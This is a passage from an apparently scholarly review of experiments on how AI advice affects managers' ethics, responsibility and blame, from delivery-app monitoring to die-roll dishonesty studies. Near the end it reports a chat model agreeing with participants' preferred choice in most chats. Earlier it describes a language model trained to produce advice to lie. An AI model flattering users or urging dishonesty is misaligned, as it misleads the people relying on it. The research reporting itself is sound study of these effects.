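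Finally, the two papers are not independent. Guohua He and Puchu Zhao co-wrote both, and Guohua He was the corresponding author on the employee study, according to Shenzhen University's *Assistant Professor He Guohua Publishes Groundbreaking AI Ethics Research* (2025). A team can properly test its own theory twice, and finding the same pattern in two countries is a strength. But the papers share a theory and a type of design, so a weakness in one may well affect the other. The case for the relativism account would be much stronger if a team with no stake in it obtained the same results.

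### ChatGPT and the delivery drivers

Another experiment examined what people propose when they consult AI about a problem with staff. For *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Geleilate and Humberd (2024) asked MBA students to imagine they were managers in Amazon's delivery division. In the scenario, drivers had to use a phone app that recorded hard braking, speeding and phone use, but many were switching it off. They found it invasive and sometimes inaccurate, and complained that it gave them no chance to explain what had happened on the road. They were also under pressure to meet strict deadlines. The company needed the data for its safety reporting.

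Every student proposed three solutions in their own words. One group had to consult ChatGPT first, and the other had to rely on their own reflections and experience. The ChatGPT group was about twice as likely to propose control-based solutions, such as punishing drivers who didn't use the app, adding cameras, hiring outside auditors or encouraging drivers to report each other. The other group was more likely to suggest listening to the drivers, negotiating over working conditions or reassessing their workloads.

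This is mainly a finding about management style. Control can be ethically justified, since a manager who insists on an app that detects speeding may be protecting pedestrians. A manager can also listen kindly to the drivers but leave impossible deadlines in place. Some of the proposals raise ethical problems. It is unfair to punish drivers who say the app is inaccurate without hearing their side, and extra cameras intrude further on people who already feel watched. But the study compared control-oriented solutions with people-oriented ones and did not rate their fairness. To measure an ethical effect, researchers would have to score each proposal on questions such as whether drivers could appeal and whether the monitoring went further than safety required.

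Geleilate and Humberd think that merely using the technology puts people in a detached, analytical frame of mind. They point out that ChatGPT's users proposed more control than the other group even when it suggested humane solutions. They also suggest that managers may come to see employees as data points and shift responsibility for decisions to the tool. Psychologists call this distancing from one's own moral standards "moral disengagement".

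The evidence for this explanation is thin. A conversation that includes humane suggestions may also include controlling ones, and participants may have picked those. The comparison group was asked to draw on their own experience, which may have led them to remember how it felt to be watched at work. The difference could therefore come partly from reflection in that group rather than from ChatGPT in the other. A third group that received the same suggestions from a human consultant would help separate these possibilities. "Twice as likely" is hard to interpret without a baseline, since it could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

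Other research makes it more plausible that AI changes which options managers consider. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes a randomised trial with 305 MBA students. It tested whether people consider a different mix of strategies when a language model helps them work out what the problem is, rather than only helping them produce and judge ideas. Students who had help produced more alternatives. The trial was about strategy, not ethics, but it shows why the number of options is a poor guide to their quality. A manager could receive ten ways to make drivers keep the app on without considering whether the deadlines are the problem.

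That would be a failure of noticing in Rest's sense, since noticing includes seeing what one could do. The manager's principles and reasoning could still be intact. This explanation is more modest than moral relativism or moral disengagement, and it fits the delivery experiment at least as well.

### Losing the skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed the idea of moral deskilling in 2015. Machines had taken over the work that gave machinists and artisans their practical knowledge, and Vallor argued that technology could weaken moral skills in a similar way. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as a loss of skill at making moral decisions, caused by too little experience and practice. Vallor didn't think the loss was inevitable, and argued that technology could also help people develop moral skills.

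Green compares ethics to flying. Autopilot could in principle handle a whole flight, but airlines and pilots reserve it for the uneventful parts so that pilots keep practising take-off and landing. Much moral behaviour is also automatic; most people, for example, find it easy not to steal. Skill matters in difficult cases, such as resisting pressure to do wrong or weighing a complicated situation. Green warns that if people hand these cases to AI, few may be left who can tell when it makes a mistake.

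The comparison shows that the effect should depend on which part of the work the software does. If it arranges interviews and collects references, the recruiting manager may have more time to think about whom to refuse and why. If it produces a ranked list and the manager works down from the top, the software has taken over the difficult judgments and left the manager the routine work. Firms using the software in either way would say that they use AI in recruitment, so a survey that asked only about AI use would group them together.

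MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hazards of Putting Ethics on Autopilot* links skill loss to nudges, the techniques companies use to steer employees or customers towards particular actions. Companies can now customise AI assistants to steer staff more precisely, and the article warns that over time this may make people less willing and able to reflect on the ethics of their decisions. In one example, an assistant offers customer-facing workers bonus points for keeping a five-star rating. Once the rating becomes the goal, it stops being a good measure of service (Goodhart's law), and a worker might protect the score by not telling a customer an unwelcome truth.

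However, the rating example is mostly about workers' willingness to act ethically rather than their capacity to do so. The worker may know that the customer deserves the truth. Removing the bonus points might quickly restore honest behaviour, but not if the worker had lost the ability to recognise the problem. The article's proposed remedy, "ethical boosting", uses prompts that encourage reflection instead of an automatic response. For example, rather than display a green button marked "recommended", an assistant could prompt the recruiting manager to consider what an applicant would think of a particular use of their data.

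University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* describes a more detailed account, published in the Academy of Management Review. Dirk Lindebaum and three co-authors examine what they call managerial phronesis, the practical wisdom that managers gain from experience, reflection and dealing with people. They argue that managers who use generative AI as a shortcut, particularly under severe time pressure, may stop asking important questions and looking for other points of view. They call the resulting loss "epistemic de-skilling". Managers who lose skill this way check the software's output less and also miss the experience that would have developed their judgment.

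In the same model, working with AI can also improve managers' judgment. Managers can use AI to challenge their assumptions and test their reasoning, and because AI systems often give poor explanations, a manager who has to justify a decision must work out the missing reasons. Lindebaum's team expects this improvement mostly where managers know they will be held accountable. It also depends on managers noticing that reasons are missing, which may be difficult when the software supports every proposal with a fluent paragraph. The model is theoretical, and Lindebaum's team offers no measurements of whether managers' judgment weakened or improved.

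All these accounts assume that practice builds moral skill, which is plausible. But the Ford recall coordinator described earlier had plenty of practice and became less troubled by deaths without getting better at weighing them. People learn from experience when they find out how their decisions turned out and have time to think about it. A recruiter seldom hears what happened to the people they rejected, whether or not they use software. If managers learned little from such decisions before AI, they have less skill to lose than the comparison with pilots suggests.

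No longitudinal study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured managers' ethical skill before and after they began working with AI. The surveys by He, Zhao and their co-authors come closest, but they measured attitudes, judgments of others and misconduct, none of which shows whether a manager can still work through a difficult case. In their *TWCF Project Description*, researchers at the Australian National University treat it as an open question whether "moral automation" will diminish moral skill as automation has diminished skill in other kinds of work.

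A large employer could test this view directly by introducing recruitment software in some offices a year before others, choosing the offices at random. Researchers would give managers in both groups realistic cases at the start and again after a year, with the software switched off. Some cases would test whether managers noticed an ethical problem that nobody had pointed out. Others would state the problem and test managers' judgment by asking for a reasoned decision. If managers did worse only while the software was running, they would be relying on it too much but would still have the skill. If they also did worse without it, and managers in the other offices didn't, that would be evidence of deskilling.

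## The view that AI advice makes managers feel more responsible

Researchers in Poznań argue that an algorithm's advice can make a manager more careful, because the algorithm cannot share the blame. They looked at the moment when the manager receives the advice, not at loosened standards or lost skills, which would take months to develop.

Suppose the HR department advises a recruiting manager to use applicants' health records. The manager can assume that HR knows the law, has considered the matter and will have to answer for the advice if an applicant complains. A manager who approves the same recommendation from software has no such assurance and expects to answer for it alone, and so has more reason to hesitate.

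This protects applicants only if managers feel more responsible when the adviser is an algorithm and act differently as a result. Most of the evidence is about how responsible managers feel.

### The Poznań experiments

In the three Journal of Business Research experiments on candidates' sensitive data, managers took more responsibility for a possible breach of ethical norms when an algorithm recommended using the data than when HR did. In morally neutral situations, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business, it made no difference whether managers worked with an algorithm or with people.

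That contrast supports the argument, because managers who simply saw themselves as being in charge of software should have felt more responsible for its neutral proposals too. The adviser's identity seems instead to matter only when there is blame to share. The university reports the direction of the effect but not its size, so the difference could be a small or large shift on a rating scale.

The university's explanation is that people in organisations spread responsibility with phrases such as "It was a decision by the team", and that this works only when the others can be blamed. It sums up the manager's thinking about the algorithm as "If I agree to this action, I will be responsible, not AI".

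Managers may instead have felt less responsible after HR's advice because they were deferring to the people whose job it is to decide such things. Unlike an algorithm, an HR department has authority over recruitment, and its staff are supposed to know employment law. A comparison with advice from a colleague in another department, who could feel guilty but had no say over hiring, would help to separate this explanation from the one based on capacity for guilt.

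The second Poznań paper, *Attribution of Responsibility in Human-AI Collaborative Marketing Decisions* by Gaczek, Leszczyński and colleagues (2025), appeared in the Journal of Business Ethics. Managers who relied directly on an AI's recommendations drew more blame for bad outcomes than managers who relied on a human team that used AI tools. They also felt more responsible and were less willing to go ahead with ethically questionable decisions.

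Researchers at Poznań University of Economics and Business offer two reasons for this. Working directly with AI makes managers very aware that they are the human who approves the proposal, whereas a team can share responsibility. The presence of AI may also remind managers to think about ethics, because AI ethics is so widely discussed. The second reason fits the study's design less well, because the human team also used AI and managers who knew this should have had the same reminder. The result therefore favours the explanation based on shared responsibility.

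In describing the two papers, the university mentions no group of managers who decided without an adviser and no attempt to vary how actively managers evaluated the advice. The experiments therefore cannot show that algorithmic recommendations make managers more careful than they would be when deciding alone. They also do not establish whether the managers who felt more responsible examined the proposal more closely or just felt more uneasy about it.

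### When a person and an AI make a mistake together

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) examined how people assign responsibility after a team makes an error. In four studies, participants read about a team that processed loan applications at a bank. The team consisted of either two people or one person and an AI system. In the scenario, an internal audit found the team responsible for an error but did not establish which member had caused it. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two members, from 0 (none to the human in question) to 100 (all to that human).

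| Study | Participants | The error | Person judged | Score with a human partner | Score with an AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified client finances | Another employee | 51.4 | about 65 |
| 2 | (same study) | Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans that clients could not repay | Oneself | 48.5 | 58.9 |
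| 4 | 601 | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| 4 | (same study) | Discriminatory lending | Another employee | 55.1 | 64.1 |

In every comparison, people assigned themselves a larger share of the responsibility when their partner was an AI, even though the story gave them no reason to think they were at fault. The gaps range from 7 points to 13 or 14 (the paper gives two slightly different averages for the falsification case).

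The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. They could therefore have chosen, even unconsciously, the analysis that gave the most striking result. This is a real concern for Study 1, where the gap was small and barely statistically significant (p = 0.036). It matters less for the overall pattern, because the same simple comparison gave much clearer results in the other three studies, and the data are public.

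Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by perceived autonomy, meaning how free someone seems to be to act on their own judgment. People see an AI system as working within limits set by others, so they see the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden it. In Study 2, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the AI partner raised the human's share of responsibility, so more than half of the effect has some other source. Participants rated autonomy after they had divided the responsibility, and may have adjusted their ratings to fit that division.

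The researchers tested two other explanations, and the results supported neither. Participants did not feel significantly more threatened in their self-worth when their partner was an AI, and those who did feel threatened took less responsibility. Participants did think that the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague and was, for example, less able to tell right from wrong, but this did not predict how they divided the responsibility. That result fits poorly with the more philosophical part of the Poznań argument, which says that managers cannot share responsibility with an algorithm because it has no conscience. The AI's limited role may matter more than its lack of a mind.

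The sliders also have a weakness as a measure of felt responsibility, because they force people to divide a fixed amount. Suppose a manager would always rate their own responsibility at 8 out of 10, a colleague's at 8 and an AI system's at 4. The manager's share is 50% with the colleague and 67% with the AI, although the manager feels no more responsible. These shares are close to the figures in Study 2. Some of the effect could therefore reflect a belief that software can't really be responsible for anything, and that belief wouldn't necessarily make managers more careful.

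In Study 1, participants with an AI partner took more responsibility than those with a human partner, but still slightly less than half. Their answers also varied much more, while most participants with a human partner stayed fairly close to an even split. An average shift towards the human can therefore hide a good number of people who put most of the blame on the AI, and a firm can't know in advance which of its managers would do this.

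The filing error in Study 2 had about as large an effect as the falsified finances, although its only consequence was overtime for another team. This seems to contradict the Poznań finding that the adviser's identity matters only when a decision breaks an ethical norm. But even a filing error is something people can be blamed for, and a morally neutral recruitment decision may not be.

These participants came from an online panel and imagined working at a bank. Most were probably not managers. They also judged a mistake that had already happened. The studies show whom people consider responsible, but not whether someone who expects to be held responsible would have checked the loans more carefully.

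### When managers look for someone to blame

Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking*, studied a situation in which managers could gain from passing the blame. Their 143 participants worked in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, had budget responsibility and supervised at least one employee. Each played the head of a business unit making walking aids, who had to decide how many to produce. An adviser, described either as a human marketing expert or as an AI, recommended a sales forecast, which the manager could change.

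The researchers had deliberately made the forecast bad. Managers earned slightly more money for better forecasts, so they had a reason to correct it. If the final figure was off by more than 10%, the fictional board would question their competence and demand a written justification. But the researchers made the adviser "blamable" for some managers by telling them that they would not have to write a justification if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged.

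Managers changed a human expert's forecast by 5.1% on average when they could not blame the expert, and by only 2.8% when they could. They changed the AI's forecast by 5.2% when they could not blame it and by 6.0% when they could. Managers therefore deferred more to the expert when they could blame the expert, but did not do the same with the AI. As Aschauer and colleagues suggest, they probably doubted that a superior would accept "the algorithm told me to" as an excuse.

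This behaviour fits the Poznań argument well, but the managers' feelings don't. They felt less responsible when the adviser was blamable, whether it was the AI or the expert. A rule that excused managers for following the software was enough to make them feel less responsible. Whether an algorithm can share the blame thus seems to depend partly on the employer. If a firm tells its recruiters that nobody will question a rejection that follows the software's score, it has made the software blamable, whether or not a machine can be guilty.

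The evidence is only suggestive. Just 23 managers had an expert they could blame and 33 had an AI they could blame, and the difference between the two groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Some managers may have wanted to avoid writing the justification. Aschauer and colleagues answer that such managers would have left the AI's forecast alone too, which is a fair reply but depends on the same uncertain difference. The finding is also about bad forecasts, which cost the firm money but are not unethical in the way that invading someone's privacy is.

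### Leaving a moral choice to a machine

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave 5,639 people across two experiments a moral decision between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers made the resulting donation for one participant in ten. Instead of choosing themselves, half of the participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and the other half could delegate it to another participant. Those who delegated would not learn the outcome.

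In the first experiment, 17% of participants delegated the choice when they could hand it to an AI, and about 7% did when they could hand it to a person. In the second, with samples chosen to resemble the German and US populations, the figures were 28% and 18%. Most participants still decided for themselves, but they were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person.

The second experiment also varied whether the donation was real or imaginary. When it was real, more people delegated to the AI (30%, against 26% when it was imaginary) and fewer delegated to a person (16%, against 21%). People who delegated also rated their responsibility about three-quarters of a point lower on a five-point scale than people who kept the decision, and the difference was larger when they had delegated to an AI. This difference in responsibility is only a correlation, and people who already felt less responsible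 may have been more willing to delegate. Among those who kept the decision, ratings of responsibility were slightly higher when the alternative was an AI, which is at least in line with what the Poznań researchers found.

Hüholt and Szech think that people persuade themselves to trust the AI. Participants who could delegate to it rated its moral abilities higher when the donation was real than when it was imaginary. Participants who could delegate only to a person showed no such difference. It is hard to see why a real donation would make an AI seem better at moral decisions unless people wanted a reason to use it. But the difference was small, about a fifth of a point on the five-point scale.

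Participants' own explanations suggest something different. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said that it would make a better decision, and 19% said that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4% gave the first reason and 44% gave the second. People may have chosen the AI because they thought it was more competent, or they may have said so because competence is a more respectable reason than wanting to be rid of a decision. The same two explanations are possible when a manager says that the software "is just better at spotting talent".

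The donation choice also had no wrong answer, since both charities save children's lives. Someone who leaves the choice to an AI may only be admitting uncertainty. The experiment shows that people use AI to avoid difficult moral decisions, but it doesn't show whether they also do so to avoid responsibility for bad ones.

Decisions about dismissals are closer to what managers face. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany whether they would leave staffing decisions to an algorithm. They tended to hand over dismissals more readily than promotions, as one would expect if they wanted to avoid blame. But this depended heavily on whether they had been able to try the algorithm beforehand and how far they trusted machine and human forecasts. Overall, their reluctance to use an algorithm outweighed their wish to avoid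 blame.

Other research concerns the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes growing evidence that AI diminishes users' sense of responsibility for the consequences of their decisions. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) similarly reports that AI input diffuses users' perceived responsibility for racial bias.

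These findings and the Poznań results could both be right if advice from software lowers a manager's sense of responsibility but advice from HR lowers it further.

### How others judge the manager

Part of feeling responsible is expecting others to hold one responsible, so it matters whether they do. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) measured this with real money in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* and, unusually, included decisions made without advice. Decision-makers could take 100 points for themselves, or take 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset fund. Before choosing, some read advice to be selfish or generous, written by a person or by GPT-4, and others read none. Another 633 people then learned what kind of advice, if any, each decision-maker had received and what they had chosen. These evaluators could spend their own points to punish the decision-maker,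 who lost three points for every point spent.

Evaluators spent an average of 5.4 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice, and 4.3 points, about a fifth less, when the decision-maker had followed selfish advice. Whether the advice came from a person or from GPT-4 made no difference. Evaluators spent the most, 6.1 points, to punish selfish decision-makers who had ignored advice to be generous.

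The evaluators held selfish decision-makers more responsible after AI advice than after human advice, but didn't punish them more. Surveys that measure only blame may therefore overstate what a manager has to fear from following an algorithm. Following advice would give a manager some protection, whether it came from an AI or a person, but overriding advice to protect applicants' privacy would look worse than acting without advice.

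These evaluators knew only the direction of the advice. In a company, the people who judge a manager know more. They may have seen the recommendation itself and may think that any competent manager should have rejected it.

Other studies of onlookers have different results because they examine different ways of dividing the work between people and machines. *When Humans Collaborate with AI* (2023) reports four experiments on medical triage, tax filing and the grading of students, in which an AI made the first assessment and a human then made the judgment. Participants put more of the blame on the human. For delegated tasks, Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues, *Hiding Behind Machines*, in which people whose delegated task turned out badly received less punishment if they had given it to a machine rather than a person.

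What the AI replaces also matters. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes research led by the philosopher Louis Longin on people who use assistants for tasks such as navigation. Onlookers divided responsibility between the user and an AI assistant, but not between the user and an ordinary instrument. People therefore seem to treat AI as something between a tool and a colleague. Managers may be left with more of the blame when AI replaces their HR advisers, and with less when it replaces a spreadsheet.

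### Why the findings differ

Whether people take advice or delegate probably explains much of the disagreement, because someone who approves a proposal has less room to deny responsibility. In the donation experiments, people who delegated never had to find out what the delegate chose. People may feel unusually exposed when they approve a machine's proposal but unusually relieved when they leave the whole decision to it.

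The human alternative to AI also differs between studies. In the Poznań recruitment experiments it was an HR department, whose expertise and authority make it easy to shift responsibility onto. In the donation experiments it was a stranger with no special knowledge, and leaving a moral choice to a stranger is hard to justify. Even if people felt the same about AI in both sets of experiments, it would look like a poor way to avoid responsibility compared with HR and a good one compared with the stranger.

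An earlier experiment on dishonest advice supports this explanation. According to Leib and colleagues, participants felt they shared responsibility as much with an AI adviser as with a human one. Like the Poznań study, the experiment compared human advice with AI advice, but its human advisers had no authority over the people they advised. HR's standing in the company may reduce managers' sense of responsibility more than the fact that its advice comes from people.

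Imagined stakes are a problem for the more hopeful studies. In the second donation experiment, AI was about 5 percentage points more popular than a human delegate when the donation was imaginary and about 14 points more popular when it was real, so the imaginary version understated people's willingness to leave the decision to a machine. The Poznań recruitment experiments and the bank studies also relied on scenarios, in which people can accept responsibility without facing any consequences. Nobody has shown that real stakes would reverse the Poznań result, since the donation experiments concerned delegation, but the stronger preference for AI when the donation was real is a reason for caution.

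The effect of timing is less clear. Before a decision, people who feel responsible can still act on that feeling. After harm has occurred, accepting responsibility may bring punishment, so people have a stronger motive to deny it. Participants in the bank studies took extra responsibility after an audit despite this motive, which makes the finding more impressive. But they still assigned more responsibility to others than to themselves. With an AI partner, they gave another employee 64 points and themselves 56 for the same error. Hüholt and Szech cite similar work by Dong and Bocian, in which people assigned more responsibility to AI for their own wrongdoing than for other people's.

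Comparing the study designs doesn't resolve all of the conflict. Hüholt and Szech also cite an experiment by Kirchkamp and Strobel, who found no significant difference in perceived responsibility between all-human teams and teams of humans and AI. The bank studies made a similar comparison but had a different result. Their participants read about an audit of their imagined team, while Kirchkamp and Strobel studied people who shared a decision and could behave selfishly. It is unclear whether that explains the different results.

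### From feeling responsible to acting ethically

The marketing study offers more direct evidence on conduct than the other Poznań paper, because managers who worked with AI both felt more responsible and were less willing to go ahead. However, their willingness was only a stated intention.

Feeling responsible may also make managers reject advice of every kind. *Artificial Intelligence in Managerial Decisions* reports that marketing managers who felt highly responsible for a decision were less likely to accept recommendations in general, though the effect differed between human and AI advice. This reluctance would protect job applicants if the software proposed using their health records. But if it recommended hiding applicants' photographs and ages from interviewers, a manager who refused so that the decision still felt like their own would be acting independently at the expense of fairness.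 Feeling responsible helps only if managers can also tell good recommendations from bad ones.

What managers feel responsible for matters just as much. The recruiting manager may feel strongly responsible to the company for finding someone who will stay, and use the health records for that reason. The Poznań researchers avoided this ambiguity by asking about responsibility for a breach of ethical norms. If they had asked generally about "the outcome", a devoted manager and an unscrupulous one might have given the same answer.

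A feeling of responsibility could also result from overriding a recommendation rather than cause the override. In the forecasting experiment, managers who changed the recommendation more felt more responsible for the final figure, but the researchers asked about responsibility only after the managers had decided. Changing a forecast may make it feel like one's own. If so, approving every proposal might itself leave a manager feeling little responsibility.

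In the same experiment, managers felt less responsible when they could blame the AI than when they couldn't, yet they corrected its bad forecast at least as much. They may have wanted the bonus or expected the excuse to fail, and neither reason depends on feeling responsible. Resistance to a machine can have other sources too. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott report that employees followed unethical instructions less when they came from an AI supervisor than from a human one (*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*), though instructions differ from advice.

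Feeling responsible can make people behave worse after something goes wrong. An employee who expects to be blamed for the software's mistake has a reason not to report it. Nyilasy and colleagues warn of unfair blame, burnout and scapegoating, and that firms may blame the person and leave the fault in the system. They did not measure whether participants would report an error, apologise or compensate the customers, so their study does not show that responsibility has this effect.

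To test properly whether feeling more responsible makes managers act more ethically, researchers would have to change how responsible managers feel without changing the adviser, for instance by telling half of them that their names will appear on the decision. They would then need to check whether those managers rejected unethical recommendations more often without also rejecting ethical ones more often, because managers who rejected both more often might simply be resisting advice.

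### Could the effect fade?

The Poznań researchers themselves ask whether the "responsibility reflex" will survive once AI is no longer new. If managers are careful because approving an algorithm's proposal still feels unusual, the effect should weaken as they approve more proposals without incident. A recruiter who has accepted the software's shortlist every week for two years may give little thought to being the human in charge.

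The effect could also weaken if AI seems more independent. In the bank studies, it came partly from the belief that AI acts within narrow limits. Managers may find that hard to believe of an AI agent that runs a search, contacts candidates and defends its shortlist in conversation. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect could reverse if people saw the AI as having broad independent authority, or the human as merely following a procedure. The university in Poznań also raises the possibility that people will begin to treat a sufficiently complex system as an independent party and pass responsibility to it.

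The forecasting experiment provides weak evidence of this. Among managers who could blame the AI, those who felt less comfortable interacting with it changed its bad forecast by 6.9%, compared with 4.5% for those who felt more comfortable. Aschauer and colleagues took this comfort as a measure of how socially competent the AI seemed, and concluded that managers are readier to use a socially competent AI as a scapegoat. The result is tentative (p = 0.071), and the managers had only read a description of the AI. But if it holds, making workplace AI more pleasant to talk to could also make managers readier to blame it.

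The effect could last if people face consequences for relying on AI. Leib and colleagues mention lawyers whom courts have fined between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice. Managers who regularly see "the AI told me" fail as an excuse may keep feeling responsible long after the technology has become ordinary. An employer that accepts the excuse would teach them that they can blame the AI.

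None of these experiments followed the same managers as they grew used to AI, so nobody knows which influence is stronger. Gaczek's planned experiments would at least have professionals work with real AI agents built on language models, rather than read about an algorithm.

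## The view that the advice matters more than whether a machine gives it

The recruiting manager may want to use applicants' health records before anyone recommends it. Some researchers expect the manager to be about as likely to follow advice to use them from an algorithm as from a colleague. They disagree with the Poznań researchers, who found more reluctance when the adviser was an algorithm, and with the idea that machines are especially likely to corrupt people.

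Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* why the advice might matter more than its source. Advice to lie gives people an excuse that makes lying easier to justify. It suggests that others lie or find lying acceptable, and it lets the liar share responsibility with the adviser. If people accept this excuse from a machine as readily as from a person, the source of the advice won't matter. Advice to be honest is less attractive because following it means giving up money, although it may reassure those who were going to tell the truth anyway.

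Software could recommend dishonesty even if nobody designed it to. Some companies use software that analyses recordings of sales calls and advises staff on how to sell more. If customers bought more when deceived, the software might detect the pattern and recommend deception.

There were also good reasons to expect the source to matter. Many people dislike leaving moral questions to algorithms, and a human adviser may be a better guide to what other people find acceptable. But a language model learns from the writing of many people, so its advice could seem more representative than one stranger's opinion.

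### Advice to lie, from a person and from a model

Leib and colleagues recruited 367 people to write advice for someone about to do a version of the die-roll task. Some advisers could earn £3 if a reader reported honestly, and others could earn it if a reader reported a six. The researchers then trained GPT-J, a small open-source language model, on the human texts so that it would produce both honest and dishonest advice. After screening all the texts for clarity and coherence, they randomly chose 20 honest and 20 dishonest texts written by people, and the same number written by GPT-J.

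Another 1,817 people did the task, rolling a die in private and reporting the result. They could earn 50 pence for each point they reported, though the researchers paid only one participant in ten. Because the rolls were private, the researchers couldn't tell which individuals lied. But honest reports would average 3.5 and include about 17% sixes, so a group that reports more than this must contain liars.

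One group received no advice. The others read honest or dishonest advice written by a person or by GPT-J. Half of these groups learned which had written it, and the other half learned only that both were equally likely.

| Advice | Average report, author not disclosed | Sixes, author not disclosed | Average report, author disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 21% | – |
| Honest, by a person | 3.93 | 19% | 3.88 |
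| Honest, by GPT-J | 4.01 | 22% | 4.07 |
| Dishonest, by a person | 4.59 | 39% | 4.59 |
| Dishonest, by GPT-J | 4.60 | 32% | 4.62 |

Without advice, people over-reported by about half a point on average. Dishonest advice more than doubled this, to 1.1 points. Honest advice made no detectable difference, even though there was room for it to reduce over-reporting.

Human and AI advice to lie had almost identical effects on the average report. The 95% confidence interval rules out a large difference between them, but it allows a gap of nearly 0.3 points in either direction, which is about half the effect of the dishonest advice itself. Human advice to lie produced more sixes than GPT-J's did, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

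The advisers could earn the bonus only if their reader reported a six, which might have made the dishonest texts unusually pushy. The researchers therefore collected more advice from 207 people who would earn whatever their reader earned, and trained GPT-J on that too. Reports were again higher than in the group without advice, although in one of the four new groups the difference just missed statistical significance. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, later reanalysed the original data and reproduced all the main findings. That makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but they didn't repeat the experiment with new people.

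Among participants who were told whether a person or a machine had written their advice, those who received dishonest advice rated over-reporting as more justifiable than those who received honest advice, with averages of 41 and 28 on a scale from 0 to 100. They also thought over-reporting was more common and more appropriate. Whether a person or a machine had written the advice made no significant difference to any of these ratings. These results are what we would expect if dishonest advice works by giving people an excuse. But participants answered after they had reported their rolls, and Leib and colleagues acknowledge that people may have lied first and adjusted their opinions afterwards.

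Participants may also have taken the advice as a sign that the researchers didn't mind if they lied, because the researchers had passed it on. That would explain equally well why it made no difference whether a person or a machine wrote the advice. Similarly, a manager may assume that software the firm has paid for wouldn't recommend anything the firm objects to.

### Does it help to disclose that the adviser is an AI?

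A popular remedy for the risks of AI advice is to tell people when advice comes from an AI, in the hope that they will be more careful with it. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires disclosure when people interact with systems such as chatbots.

In the die-roll experiment, telling participants that GPT-J had written the dishonest advice made almost no difference to their reports, which averaged 4.60 when they weren't told who wrote it and 4.62 when they were. The disclosure gave them new information, since participants who had to guess the author were right only half the time (401 out of 803).

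However, the participants who had to guess already knew that an AI might have written the advice. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when people wrongly believe that the advice came from a person. Suppose HR sends the recruiting manager a memo that someone copied from a chatbot without checking it. The manager may follow it because HR is supposed to know the law. Disclosing the memo's source would remove that reason, and could matter much more than it did in the experiment, where neither adviser had any standing.

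The researchers also told participants only how the advice had come about, not that some human advisers would earn money if the reader reported a six. Leib and colleagues think people might react differently if they knew what an adviser stood to gain. An "AI-generated" label is probably less useful to a manager than a note that the vendor designed the system to reduce staff turnover and never checked whether applicants had agreed to the use of their records. The label would still have other uses, such as helping a rejected applicant find out how the firm reached its decision.

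### What later experiments found

GPT-J was far less capable than today's models, so findings about it may not apply to them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used answers that ChatGPT had given in December 2022. They asked 1,269 participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Before answering, each participant read advice for or against pushing, attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor", with or without a supporting argument.

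When ChatGPT argued in favour of pushing, 70% of participants thought it was right, compared with 27% when it argued against. When ChatGPT gave a recommendation without arguments, the figures were 77% and 23%. The moral advisor's recommendations had similar effects (75% and 18% with arguments, 78% and 19% without). Neither the source nor the presence of reasons made a statistically significant difference.

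This finding supports the view that the content of advice matters more than its source, but the excuse theory can't explain it, because nobody earned anything by choosing one answer over the other. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a moral dilemma is unpleasant and that any advice offers an easy way to escape it. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Those who followed ChatGPT gave it less moral authority than others gave the moral advisor, but they found its identically worded advice more plausible. They may have accepted the answer first and then looked for a reason to respect it.

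Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested a much newer model, ChatGPT-5.5, with real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Those who first discussed the decision in a live chat with the model chose to give £25.80 on average, those who discussed it with another person £28.30, and those who decided alone £30.40. The differences were not statistically significant.

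Participants rated the model's advice as far more trustworthy, rational and convincing than human advice, but their donations were no different. A firm that surveys its managers about how much they trust their software would therefore learn little about whether the software changes what they do.

The chats also weaken the claim that the source doesn't matter. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. In conversation with participants, the donations it suggested averaged only £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. It affirmed what the participant wanted to do in 87% of chats, while human advisers did so in 47%. The die-roll experiment held the advice constant to isolate the effect of its source, but in ordinary use people and machines may give different advice. A recruiting manager who hints at wanting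 to use the health records may get more encouragement from a chatbot than from a colleague. The harm would then come from the content of the advice, which would depend on the choice of adviser.

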